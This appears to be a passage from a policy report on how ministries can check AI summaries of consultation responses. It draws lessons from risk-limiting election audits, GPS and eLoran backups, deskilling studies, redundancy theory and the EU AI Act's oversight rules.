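The court also found that preventing errors, protecting secrecy and producing quick results did not justify less public control. Machines that keep a record voters can check can prevent spoiled ballots and counting mistakes just as well, and voters can inspect a paper record in private. The constitution does not require a result soon after the polls close, and German hand counts usually produce a provisional one within hours. The court did accept that postal voting, which is harder for the public to observe, is justified because it lets more people take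 part.

Anyone can watch and understand part of a paper count, so although no citizen can watch every polling station, a fraud large enough to change the result would have to escape many observers.

The court did not ban voting machines and named several acceptable designs, including machines that print each vote for the voter to check and scanners that count paper ballots. It let the 2005 result stand because there was no sign that the machines had malfunctioned or been tampered with. Still, the 2005 election was the last Bundestag election in which local authorities could use voting machines, according to the federal returning officer's page *Voting machines*.

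### Software independence

Three years before the ruling, the American computer scientists Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed a similar rule for engineers in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*. They call a voting system software-independent if no unnoticed fault or alteration in its program can change the result undetectably. Testers may miss a fault, but if it changes who wins, there must be evidence that would reveal it.

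If a paperless voting machine gives 500 of one candidate's votes to another, its memory, its printout and any recount will all show the same wrong totals. If a scanner makes the same error with paper ballots, a hand count would reveal it. The ballots also make it possible to correct the result without holding the election again.

A country can therefore use scanners at every election without depending on them, as long as it keeps the ballots safe and has people who can count them. If the scanners break down, the count can still go ahead more slowly. An AI summary can meet the same standard if the ministry keeps the original responses in a form that people can read. But software independence guarantees only that somebody could find a fault, so officials still have to look for one.

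### How a ballot-polling audit works

A full hand count is the surest way to check a reported result, but it is slow and usually unnecessary. A risk-limiting audit examines randomly chosen ballots until there is strong evidence that the reported winner won, and becomes a full hand count if that evidence does not appear. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full count when the reported winner actually lost. A 5 per cent limit means that the audit would correct a wrong result at least 95 per cent of the time, not that 5 per cent of audited results are wrong.

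The simplest kind is a ballot-polling audit, which needs only the reported totals and the paper. Orange County, California, tried one in June 2018. The protocol, which Verified Voting (2020) published, works as follows:

1. Officials list every batch of ballots and how many it contains. Orange County checked the scanner's figures by weighing the batches on a precision scale.
2. At a public meeting, people roll a ten-sided die 20 times. A program uses the resulting number to choose ballots at random.
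3. Staff fetch the chosen ballots, and people read the votes on them.
4. A running score, T, starts at 1. Each ballot for the reported winner multiplies T by 2s, where s is the winner's reported share of the vote. Each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 2(1 − s).
5. If T reaches 1 divided by the risk limit, the audit stops and the result stands. Otherwise people read more ballots.
6. If T has not reached that level after a set number of ballots, which was 1,000 in Orange County, officials count every ballot by hand. The hand count replaces the reported result.

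Suppose the reported winner of a two-way race has 55 per cent of the vote and the risk limit is 5 per cent. Each sampled ballot for the winner multiplies the test statistic T by 1.1, each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.9, and the audit stops when T reaches 20. After 100 ballots that split 55–45, T is only about 1.65. After 600 ballots that split 330–270, T is 20.2 and the audit stops. If those 600 had split 327–273, T would have been about 11 and the audit would have continued.

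The rule limits the risk because T behaves like the winnings from a fair bet. If the race was a tie, each ballot is equally likely to raise or lower T by a tenth, so T's average value stays at 1. T can never fall below zero, so if it reached 20 in more than 5 per cent of audits, those audits alone would push the average above 1. If the reported winner lost, each ballot is more likely to lower T than to raise it, so T is even less likely to reach 20.

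When the reported share is correct, a standard approximation gives the average number of ballots the audit needs:

average ballots ≈ [ln(1/α) + ½ ln(2s)] / [s ln(2s) + (1 − s) ln(2(1 − s))]

Here α is the risk limit and ln is the natural logarithm. The numerator is how far T must rise on a logarithmic scale, plus a small allowance for overshooting, and the denominator is its average rise per ballot. In the example this is 3.043/0.00501, or about 608 ballots. Huang, Rivest and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods*, calculated a slightly lower average of 572 for an election with 20,000 ballots, partly because their audits switched to a full count after 2,000 draws.

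The number needed varies a great deal from one audit to the next, and it rises steeply as the race gets closer. These figures, for a 10 per cent risk limit, come from Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues (2020), in *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits*:

| Winner's lead | Average ballots needed | One audit in ten needs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 119 | 244 |
| 10 points | 469 | 974 |
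| 4 points | 2,902 | 6,055 |
| 2 points | 11,562 | 24,155 |
| 1 point | 46,150 | 96,469 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of ballots an audit must check, so a race as close as Florida's in 2000 would need a full hand count. The total number of votes cast has little effect. Lindeman and Stark calculate that an audit of about 97 ballots could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 win in California, where 13.7 million people voted.

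Auditors need to check fewer ballots if the scanner records how it read each one, because they can then compare its reading with their own, ballot by ballot. Lindeman and Stark's rule for this kind of comparison audit requires 48 ballots instead of 469 when the lead is ten points, the risk limit is 10 per cent and the audit finds no discrepancies.

### Audits after the 2026 midterms

Colorado completed the first statewide risk-limiting audit in 2017. Sixteen states now use these audits, according to the Texas secretary of state's office, and Texas began its first in November 2026 under a 2021 law. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that the Senate race was among those selected. James Talarico had won it by 12 points, or about 1.19 million votes. By the formula above, a ballot-polling audit with a 5 per cent risk limit would need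 about 420 ballots on average to confirm that lead.

Focal News reported that Colorado's audit found no discrepancies in its midterm results (*Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says*, 2026). It also reported that Georgia officials hand-counted more than a million ballots to check 20 contests, and that 99.98 per cent of the votes examined matched the reported results (*Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match*, 2026). Georgia has counted whole batches of ballots in earlier audits, which takes far more work than drawing single ballots. Lindeman and Stark note that 100 ballots drawn one by one can be almost as informative as 100 entire precincts.

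### A sampling check for AI summaries

A ministry that uses AI to summarise a consultation could borrow much of this procedure. It would list all the responses, draw 300 at random and give them to people who have not seen the AI's output. These readers would write down every distinct argument they found, and someone else would compare their list with the summary.

If 1 per cent of all responses express a particular view, the chance that none of the 300 does is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5 per cent. The readers therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of meeting the view at least once:

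1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

For a 95 per cent chance of including a view at least once, a random sample needs to be about 3 divided by the view's share of responses. That means about 60 responses for a view found in 5 per cent of them, and about 3,000 for a view found in 0.1 per cent. The Department for Transport already asks officials to read a random sample, but they have the AI's list of themes in front of them, so they lose the benefit of a blind check.

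The 95 per cent figure applies to one view at a time. If ten different views each appear in 1 per cent of responses, the chance that 300 responses include all ten is about 60 per cent. If readers miss one in five occurrences of a view, the chance of finding a single 1 per cent view falls from 95 to 91 per cent.

Readers who find a missing argument in one response out of 300 can tell little about how common it is, because the true share could be anywhere from below 0.01 per cent to almost 2 per cent. But once they have found it, officials can search all the responses for similar points.

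A simple random sample is wasteful when many responses are copies of the same campaign letter. Campaigns supplied so many responses to the Independent Water Commission that a random 300 would have included only about 11 from anyone else. It would be better to set identical letters aside, read one of each, and sample the remaining responses, including campaign letters to which people had added their own words.

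The ministry should either draw the sample after the summary is final or keep the selection secret until then. Otherwise, the people running the AI tool could find out which responses the readers have and make sure that the tool handles those well. Rolling dice in public to choose the sample would also show outsiders that officials had not picked convenient responses.

### Where the comparison with ballots fails

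An election audit depends on every ballot having a correct reading under rules that officials set in advance. The British consultation tests showed that themes have no such agreed reading. Even a full hand count would not establish the right answer, so a ministry cannot attach a risk limit to a summary.

Reading more responses does not solve this problem. Suppose 48 per cent of responses are mainly about cost and 52 per cent mainly about fairness. If readers mistake one in ten of the fairness responses for responses about cost, they will find cost ahead by about 53 to 47. A larger sample would only make them more confident in the wrong answer. The check is much better at finding a missing argument than at deciding which of two common themes is ahead, because an argument is either in the summary or not, and anyone who doubts the readers can read the response.

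Sampling also cannot show whether a response is genuine. If a company submits 5,000 letters under invented names, the sample will include some of them, and they may read like genuine ones. Election audits have a similar limit. Verified Voting points out that the Orange County audit tested only the count, not voter registration or access to the polls. To find fake responses, officials have to contact some of the supposed senders, as California's air regulator tried to do.

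Officials need a different check for points that the AI has invented. If the summary mentions an objection that no reader found, the objection may just be rare. Officials should pick some of the summary's statements at random and look for responses that support each one. This catches inventions but not omissions, so a ministry needs both checks.

### Cost, delay and records that nobody examines

The usual objection to audits is their cost, which for elections depends on how close the race is and how the audit is designed. Checking a fixed number of ballots can be more than enough for a landslide but far too little for a close race. In 2018 Wisconsin checked 135,712 ballots without confirming the winner of any contest, according to Wisconsin Election Integrity, a campaign group. The group estimates that a risk-limiting audit would have needed 37,841.

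Reading 300 consultation responses takes little time by comparison, about eight hours for one official at the pace that users of the transport department's tool reported. That is reasonable for a national consultation, but the check might not be worthwhile for one that drew 400 replies, since officials could read them all. Correcting a faulty summary is more work. If it has missed an important argument, officials may have to redo the analysis, and they will be tempted to treat the omission as minor. Election auditors avoid this temptation by deciding beforehand what will trigger a full count. A ministry could similarly commit to reading another 300 responses whenever the first sample contains an argument that the ministry would have to answer but the summary omits.

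Audits need not cause much delay either. Colorado announced the result of its audit on 19 November 2026, six days before its counties' deadline to certify their totals. In a consultation, people could read a sample of the responses while the AI sorts the rest.

A more serious objection is that a paper record is useless if nobody examines it. In some places, voters choose on a touchscreen and the machine prints the ballot. Stark's *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (2020) argues that most voters evidently do not check these printouts. If the machine prints the wrong name, an audit will confirm the wrong vote. Voters who notice can ask for a new ballot, but officials cannot tell whether the voter or the machine made the mistake. Suppose a machine misprints 100 ballots in 10,000, and one in ten of the affected voters notices and complains. Officials receive ten complaints,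 which they could easily attribute to voters' carelessness, and 90 wrong ballots are counted.

Ballots that voters mark by hand avoid this problem, but someone still has to guard them. Lindeman and Stark warn that without convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots, an audit "might be mere theater". Officials can also weaken an audit by choosing what it covers. In Orange County the registrar selected the contests to audit, although according to the protocol, ideally nobody should have the power to leave one out. Ministries could follow that advice by choosing at random which AI summaries to check.

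Written consultation responses resemble hand-marked ballots because the respondents create the record themselves. When a citizens' assembly uses AI to transcribe its discussions, software creates the record, as it does with touchscreen ballot printouts. That transcript may be the only lasting account of what people said. If the software drops a quiet speaker or mistranslates a remark, comparing the summary with the transcript won't reveal the error. To catch such errors, the assembly would need to keep the audio, with its members' consent, and have someone check randomly chosen passages of the transcript against it.

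## Satellite navigation, automated cockpits and lost skills

Checking an AI summary against the original replies requires people who can still do the work themselves. An organisation can lose that ability without deciding to give it up. The Global Positioning System (GPS), a set of American satellites whose signals are used to find a position and the exact time, began as a convenience, but whole economies now depend on it. Navigators, pilots and doctors provide evidence about what happens to human skills when machines take over the work.

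### How GPS became infrastructure

GPS was a military project, but its first chief architect, Brad Parkinson, told Congress in 1975 that civilians would be able to use it too. Dana Goward, who campaigns for backups to GPS, tells this story in the RNTF column *GPS Backup at Home* (2026). Early receivers filled racks and had seats for two operators, while a modern one is a chip that costs a few dollars. President Reagan opened the system to civil aviation in 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course. Financial transactions, air traffic control, communications networks, farming and the energy grid now all use GPS, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's staff memo *Subcommittee on Communications and Technology Hearing on June 4, 2026* (2026).

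Many of these users need the time more than the position. A good receiver can give a phone network or a stock exchange the time to within a few billionths of a second, and the signal is free. Adopting it was sensible for each company, but it left many industries relying on the same satellites. RNTF's *FCC asks about PNT alternatives* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American airwaves, called GPS "a single point of failure". Ministries could come to depend on one AI model in the same way, through a series of reasonable purchases.

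### The closure of LORAN-C

The United States used to have an alternative to GPS called LORAN-C, which grew out of a secret wartime system. Stations on land sent powerful low-frequency signals, and a receiver worked out its position from the small differences in when they arrived. President Obama declared the system obsolete in May 2009. Congress debated whether to upgrade it to a more precise version, eLoran, as a national backup to GPS, according to the government history *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*.

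Congress instead allowed the closure on two conditions, set out in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010). The Coast Guard had to certify that closing LORAN-C would not make navigation at sea less safe, and the Department of Homeland Security had to certify that LORAN-C was not needed as a backup for GPS. Both did so, and the signal ended on 8 February 2010. The closure was expected to save $190 million. FPRI's *Avoiding a Homeland Security Error That Could Leave the U.S. Flying Blind* (2010) called that figure dubious because it left out the cost of demolishing and cleaning up the sites.

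The decision was easier to defend then than it is now. Manufacturers were reluctant to build eLoran receivers without a long-term commitment from the government, and without receivers it was hard to show that eLoran was useful. Any fallback for a reliable system has this problem, because few people will invest in something they hardly ever use. Eight years after the decision, Congress ordered the Transportation Department to set up a ground-based timing backup.

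### The timing fault of January 2016

GPS runs on its own continuous time scale, while civil time occasionally gains a leap second, so the satellites broadcast a correction that converts one to the other. On 25 January 2016 the Air Force removed the oldest satellite from the fleet, which triggered a fault in the ground software, according to the official statement in RNTF's *GPS Anomaly* (2016). Fifteen satellites, half of those available, then broadcast a bad correction. *The effects of the January 2016 UTC offset anomaly on GPS-controlled clocks* (Yao, Lombardi and colleagues, 2017) reports that the error put many thousands of clocks wrong by about 13 microseconds (millionths of a second).

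Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues, in *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly*, explain how. A receiver calculates

correction = leap seconds + A₀ + A₁ × (time since the reference date)

where A₀ is a fixed offset and A₁ a very slow drift. In the bad message A₀ was −13.7 microseconds and the reference date was in May 2014, 625 days earlier. Over that time the drift added back about 0.7 microseconds, so receivers that used the whole formula were wrong by 13.0 microseconds and those that ignored the drift by 13.7. Positions stayed correct because receivers calculate them in GPS's own time.

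Receivers could have caught the fault by checking the correction's date. Corrections are normally valid for six days, and this one was from 2014. A significant number of receivers did reject it. Throughout the fault, receivers anywhere on Earth could also get a correct message from another satellite. But a date check would not have caught a wrong number with a plausible date, and a faulty AI summary is usually closer to that case.

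GPS satellites had been broadcasting bad data for more than eight hours when the Air Force confirmed that users were having trouble, and almost 14 hours passed before every satellite was correct again. The timing error was over 300 times the 40 billionths of a second allowed by the published accuracy standard. It did not breach that standard because the limit applies only 95 per cent of the time. Evaluators typically assess this over 30 days, which leaves 36 hours a month for errors of any size. GPS has a separate, stricter standard for large errors. A ministry that set only an average accuracy target for its AI tool would have no equivalent.

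The fault did not affect eLoran, which was then broadcasting in Europe, according to slides by the timing company Chronos Technology (2016). An organisation with two GPS receivers of the same careless design would have had two clocks with the same error.

### Jamming and spoofing

GPS signals are faint when they reach the ground, so a transmitter can easily jam them by drowning them out. A transmitter can also spoof the signals, imitating them so that receivers calculate a false position or time. A jammed receiver usually shows that it has lost the signal, but a spoofed one may seem to work normally.

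Both have become routine near Russia and several conflict zones. Sweden and five neighbouring countries told the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, that Russian interference had disrupted nearly 123,000 flights between January and April 2025, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* (2025). In April, the interference affected more than 27 per cent of flights in the region. Worldwide, losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights rose slightly in 2025, according to provisional figures from the airline association IATA (2026).

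The source of interference can be hard to prove. In November 2026, jamming affected 140 flights over Britain and the North Sea. Militarnyi's article was headlined *GPS Jamming Linked to a Russian Ship Disrupted 140 Flights* (2026), but the researchers said their data could not establish who was responsible.

Most of these flights are safe because aircraft and airports have other ways to navigate. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) reports that a Finnair flight to Kuopio broke off its approach because of interference, climbed away, changed runway and still landed on time. But the effects of a false signal can last after an aircraft leaves the affected area. Slides from an ICAO (2026) workshop describe 397 transatlantic flights that encountered spoofing over the Black Sea. About 74 per cent were sending reliable position data again once they left the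 area, but about 10 per cent were still sending positions with no assurance of accuracy when they reached the ocean. Similarly, a faulty AI model's errors may remain in reports and databases that people keep using after the model is switched off.

### Plans for ground-based backups

Europe, Russia and China have their own satellite systems, and many receivers use several at once. Using several would have helped in 2016, when only GPS had the error. It helps much less against jamming, because all the systems send weak signals on similar frequencies. Similarly, using several AI models helps much less against a weakness they share.

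The United States "currently lacks a backup or alternative to GPS", according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee memo. In 2024, the Transportation Department awarded about $7 million to nine companies to test possible replacements. It finished the tests in June 2025 and received the report in March 2026, according to Volpe Center's *Executing Rapid Phase of the U.S. DOT Complementary Positioning, Navigation, and Timing* (2026). The FCC sent a draft proposal on GPS alternatives to the White House for review that same month, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *FCC Sends PNT Solutions NPRM to OMB* (2026). In October, the proposal's opponents still described it as upcoming, according to Neenan's *Dozens of Groups Urge Top Trump Officials to Oppose NextNav Plan* (2026).

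Those opponents mainly object to NextNav's plan to reorganise a band of radio frequencies to make room for a ground-based backup and a 5G business. A committee of state utility regulators said that losing the band would force utilities to change more than 160 million electricity, gas and water meters, at a possible cost of $100 billion, according to Athey (2026), in *NARUC Telecom Committee Opposes NextNav's 900 MHz Plan, FCC Pole Preemption Authority*. The International Association of Fire Chiefs dropped its opposition in November and asked the FCC to keep testing the technology (Keith (2026), in *Fire Chiefs Reverse Opposition to NextNav Proposal, Urge FCC to Continue Review*). A backup gets harder to add later because others come to depend on the frequencies it would need, as utilities have for their meters.

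Britain has made a firmer commitment. The UK government's *Landmark government investment to safeguard the essential signals we all rely on* announced £155 million in November 2025 for more resilient navigation and timing, including £71 million to begin work on eLoran. The science minister said the service would be available by 2030 (Vallance (2025), in *Lord Vallance speech at Royal Institute of Navigation*). The government estimates that losing satellite navigation for 24 hours could cost £1.4 billion, about nine times the cost of the whole package. This comparison doesn't account for how likely an outage is or how much of the loss eLoran would prevent. eLoran will help only organisations that have bought and connected receivers.

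China, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Russia have kept their Loran services working, according to Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026). Britain, by contrast, has to build one.

### Navigation by the stars

By 2006 the US Navy had stopped teaching new officers to find their position from the stars. Rear Admiral Michael White, then in charge of the Navy's training, told Michigan Public (2016) that young officers had to learn a complex electronic navigation system and "we don't have infinite training time available". The trade was reasonable, since GPS is far more accurate. But the Navy worried about cyberattacks, and in 2015 the Naval Academy began teaching celestial navigation again. "There's no backup," one of its instructors told Military Times' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015).

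To find a ship's position, a navigator uses a sextant to measure the angle between a star and the horizon, and notes the exact time. An almanac gives the star's place in the sky at that moment. The navigator then uses tables or a calculation to turn the angle into a line on the chart, and the ship must be somewhere on that line. A second star gives another line, and the ship is where the two lines cross.

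These steps depend on an accurate sextant, a current almanac, a set of tables, a clock, and officers who have practised on a moving deck, all of which the Navy has to keep up. The Earth turns through one-sixtieth of a degree in four seconds, so a clock that is four seconds wrong can put the calculated position a nautical mile out. If the crew sets the clock from GPS and has no other source of time, the fallback will gradually fail after GPS does.

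*Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) describes the Academy's new course, which included three hours on celestial navigation, with homework and tests. Nearly 600 midshipmen also saw the method used on summer voyages. Three hours is enough to explain the principle but not to make anyone proficient. The Coast Guard requires its largest ships to stay proficient in celestial navigation, but according to a 2017 U.S. Naval Institute article, most sextants got more attention during the annual inventory than from officers on watch.

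A skilled navigator with a sextant can replace only part of what GPS does. A sextant gives a position accurate to within a mile or two, which is enough in mid-ocean but not in a narrow channel, and it can't synchronise a phone network. Similarly, a ministry's human readers would replace only part of what an AI tool does.

### Bainbridge's argument and airline pilots

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why such skills are hard to keep. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, along with the duty to take over when the machine fails. People therefore get the hardest cases and lose the routine work that used to keep them in practice. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated system are often former operators who built their skills over years of doing the job by hand, experience that their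 successors will not have.

Suppose an analyst used to read 10,000 consultation replies a year, and an AI tool now handles all but the 500 that are hardest for it to process. The analyst gets 95 per cent less practice, and the remaining cases are a poor guide to ordinary replies. An analyst with 20 years' experience might still manage well, but a new recruit would have to learn the job from unusual cases.

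For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had sixteen airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with flying by hand, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks. The study was small, and because it did not follow the pilots over time, it can't show how much ability each had lost.

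US rules require airline pilots to practise flying departures and arrivals by hand in a simulator. In 2022 the Federal Aviation Administration also advised, but did not require, airlines to give pilots chances to fly manually on ordinary flights. The simulator results suggest that the kind of practice matters as well as the amount. A pilot who steers by hand but follows a computer-drawn map is practising the skill that lasted best. Similarly, an official who polishes the wording of an AI summary may be practising clear writing but not the separate skill of working out what thousands of people are objecting to.

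### Doctors, students and programmers who use AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors lost skill after clinics in Poland introduced AI that highlights possible growths during bowel examinations. In examinations carried out without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients after its introduction than before.

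This is some of the most direct evidence that professionals who use AI get worse at working without it. But the study was observational, so the patients, the workload or the choice of which examinations to do without AI may also have changed. It also doesn't show whether doctors lost the ability to spot growths or got used to being prompted and looked less carefully. That habit might disappear within weeks if the AI were switched off for good.

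Experiments with students and programmers can randomly assign who gets AI, but they mostly measure whether people learn a new skill, not whether they lose an old one. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish high-school students AI help with mathematics practice. Compared with classmates who had no AI, students with an ordinary chatbot did better in practice but worse in a later exam taken without it. Students whose chatbot was designed to give hints instead of answers did about as well in the exam as the classmates without AI.

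In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant understood the library less well afterwards and were not significantly faster on average. Participants who used the assistant to understand the code tended to learn more than those who had it do the task for them.

For writing, the evidence is more favourable to AI. In *Learning not cheating* (2025), Lira and colleagues report that people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool later wrote better ones unaided than people who had practised without it, apparently because the tool showed them good examples. A cover letter is short and follows a familiar pattern, so a good example teaches a lot. It is less clear what an official would learn from a polished summary of replies they have not read, because the summary does not show which arguments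 its author considered but left out.

The results depend heavily on whether people still do the thinking themselves. The tasks were also very different from political analysis, and most of the experiments were short. The results make it plausible that officials who stop reading replies will get worse at reading them, but they can't be used to estimate how fast.

### Where the comparison with political analysis holds

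Officials read and write all day, so one who hasn't analysed a consultation for five years could probably start again within days, while an officer never trained on a sextant wouldn't know how to use one. A ministry is more likely to lose specialised knowledge, such as which objections came up last time, which groups tend to word the same complaint differently, and how to spot a point in a technical reply that could defeat the policy in court. The pilots' results fit this guess, but nobody has tested it on officials.

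The greater difference is in how people discover mistakes. A navigator who miscalculates will sooner or later see a coastline in the wrong place. In 2016 users reported the timing fault within hours because their equipment malfunctioned. No similar event exposes errors in a consultation summary, so officials get no warning that their own judgement has declined. People whose objection is missing may suspect that officials ignored them, but they cannot easily tell whether it was left out by mistake or on purpose.

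Political analysis is more like colonoscopy than navigation. A doctor who misses a growth usually doesn't know it, but clinics record how often each doctor finds one, and a falling rate can reveal a problem that no single examination would. Ministries could keep a similar record by having officials read a new set of 200 replies without AI each year and list the arguments. A panel that had studied the same replies closely could then count how many arguments the officials missed. The sets would vary in difficulty, so a single bad year would mean little, but a steady decline would be a reason to give officials more practice.

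Some skills are not worth this effort. Few people need to work out a position with printed logarithms now that a cheap calculator can do it, and the Navy probably gained more from electronic navigation than it lost when officers forgot their tables. Officials likewise have little reason to practise tallying themes or finding identical campaign letters by hand, because software does both well and anyone can check a sample of the results. The abilities citizens exercise in an assembly are different because using them is part of the assembly's purpose. For officials, the skill most worth keeping is reading unsorted replies and noticing an argument that nobody has listed, because both a manual fallback and a check on the AI depend on it.

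## Laws and proposals for keeping people able to check AI analysis

A ministry must pay a salary every year to keep an official who can find an unlisted argument in raw replies, though in most years its AI tool will work adequately without one. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that governments often need such spare capacity, which budget cutters tend to call waste.

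### The case for duplication in government

Landau describes a flight on which the rudder malfunctioned, but the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft and landed safely. Administrative reformers, by contrast, wanted government to have one office for each task and no overlap. In a passage reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), Landau objected that an organisation with the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors. If one team with one tool reads all the replies to a consultation, nobody else can notice what it missed.

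Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, describe how the carmaker Chrysler stopped keeping a stock of parts at one of its assembly lines to save money. A strike then idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike, because they had no parts. Landau and Chisholm accept that reliability is worth only so much. They want organisations to have independent experts look for ways a plan could fail, then add backups where a failure could end the whole programme.

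Duplication can sharply reduce the chance of missing an argument, provided the readers' mistakes are unrelated. If two officials read the same replies separately and each overlooks a given argument one time in ten, both will overlook it one time in 100. Three officials would all overlook it one time in 1,000. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reports that Jonathan Bendor, who developed Landau's argument, used the same figures for a car with separate brake circuits.

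The gain is much smaller if some mistakes have a common cause, such as a misleading briefing that both officials read. Engineers estimate this with the beta-factor method, which ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains. If each part fails with probability p, and a share β of its failures comes from a cause that disables every part, then

both fail ≈ ((1 − β)p)² + βp

With p at 0.1 and β at 0.2, this is 0.08² + 0.02, or about 2.6 in 100. The second official still prevents almost three-quarters of the omissions. A third official would lower the figure only to about 2.1 in 100, and adding more could not bring it below 2 in 100.

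Jones (2025) reports in a NASA presentation, *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, that common causes typically account for a tenth of failures. The share is probably larger for AI models because they often make the same mistakes. Jones recommends parts that use different technologies, come from different manufacturers and do not share a power supply, a location or controls. Such variety costs more, and Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) note that identical backups save the most on design but share any design error.

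A car with two brake circuits stops if either one works, but a reader comparing two summaries that disagree cannot tell from them which is right. A second summary is useful only if someone has the time and skill to go back to the replies and settle the difference.

### How backups can make things worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. One reason is that an added part can cause a failure that disables everything. Sagan imagines an aircraft on which 40 per cent of engine failures, such as fires, destroy the other engines too. If each engine has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance of losing all power is 10 per cent with one engine, 8.2 per cent with two and 11.5 per cent with three. A second AI tool could do similar damage if it could overwrite a ministry's only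 copy of the replies.

Sagan also objects that people, unlike engines, know about their backups and may leave the work to each other. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed it, but it crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. Similarly, an official who knows that a second team will read the same replies may skim them.

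A backup can also encourage people to take greater risks. In January 1986, managers at the company that built the space shuttle's boosters wanted to postpone the launch of Challenger because of the cold. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that the joint they were worried about had a second seal. The cold weakened both seals, and the shuttle was destroyed. Landau and Chisholm blame the accident on NASA's pursuit of efficiency. The two explanations are compatible, because managers under pressure to save time have a strong motive to trust a backup. A minister might likewise halve the time allowed for a consultation because officials "check the AI", without asking whether those officials could catch its mistakes in the time left.

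The evidence for these objections is mixed. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a site that kept adding guards. Common-cause errors made the site less secure and shirking made it inefficient, but greater risk-taking did not cause the predicted harm. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, suggests other ways adding guards could backfire, such as weakening guards' belief that they are valued members of a team. Bunn cites some evidence, partly from interviews with guards, that these other effects occurred at some American nuclear plants after 2001, but argues that all such objections show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that more guards might still help substantially.

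Norman also worries that dedicated workers get around any safeguard that delays their work, for example by writing down long passwords. Similarly, an official with a deadline may look at the AI's summary before finishing a blind check. Withholding the summary until the official has submitted an answer is safer than telling them not to look.

### What the EU AI Act requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and reject their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary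 competence, training and authority.

These duties are sensible but modest. Knowing about automation bias does not give an official an independent view of the replies, and the British consultation tests suggest that people are lenient towards answers they have already seen. Article 14 does not require a blind check or make overseers practise the task without the system.

The article does contain one rule that Landau would have recognised. When a system identifies someone from a distance, for example by their face, at least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing and border control. But both people start from the machine's proposed match, so their errors may have a common cause.

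Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The French presidential election due in April 2027 will therefore take place before they apply. Datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already use, which is after the next European Parliament election in 2029.

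### Whether political analysis counts as high-risk

Article 14 would probably not apply to a consultation tool even after these dates. The Act lists the uses that make a stand-alone system high-risk, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes this list as exhaustive. The only entry on democratic processes outside the courts covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It excludes systems whose output does not reach people directly.

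A consultation is neither an election nor a referendum, and officials normally see the AI's output first. The draft also excludes tools that research agencies use to collect, analyse and present information objectively. Consult and CAT are British, so the Act would not govern their use by British ministries, but even a French or German ministry with a similar tool would probably have no duty under Article 14. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so neither the importance of the decision nor the addition of a human reviewer changes it.

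The Commission can amend the list without a new law, provided the added use meets conditions in the Act. But a broad entry would subject a town hall that uses AI to sort 200 comments on a cycle lane to duties designed for much riskier systems. A narrower entry could cover only national consultations, or those where the law requires officials to answer significant objections.

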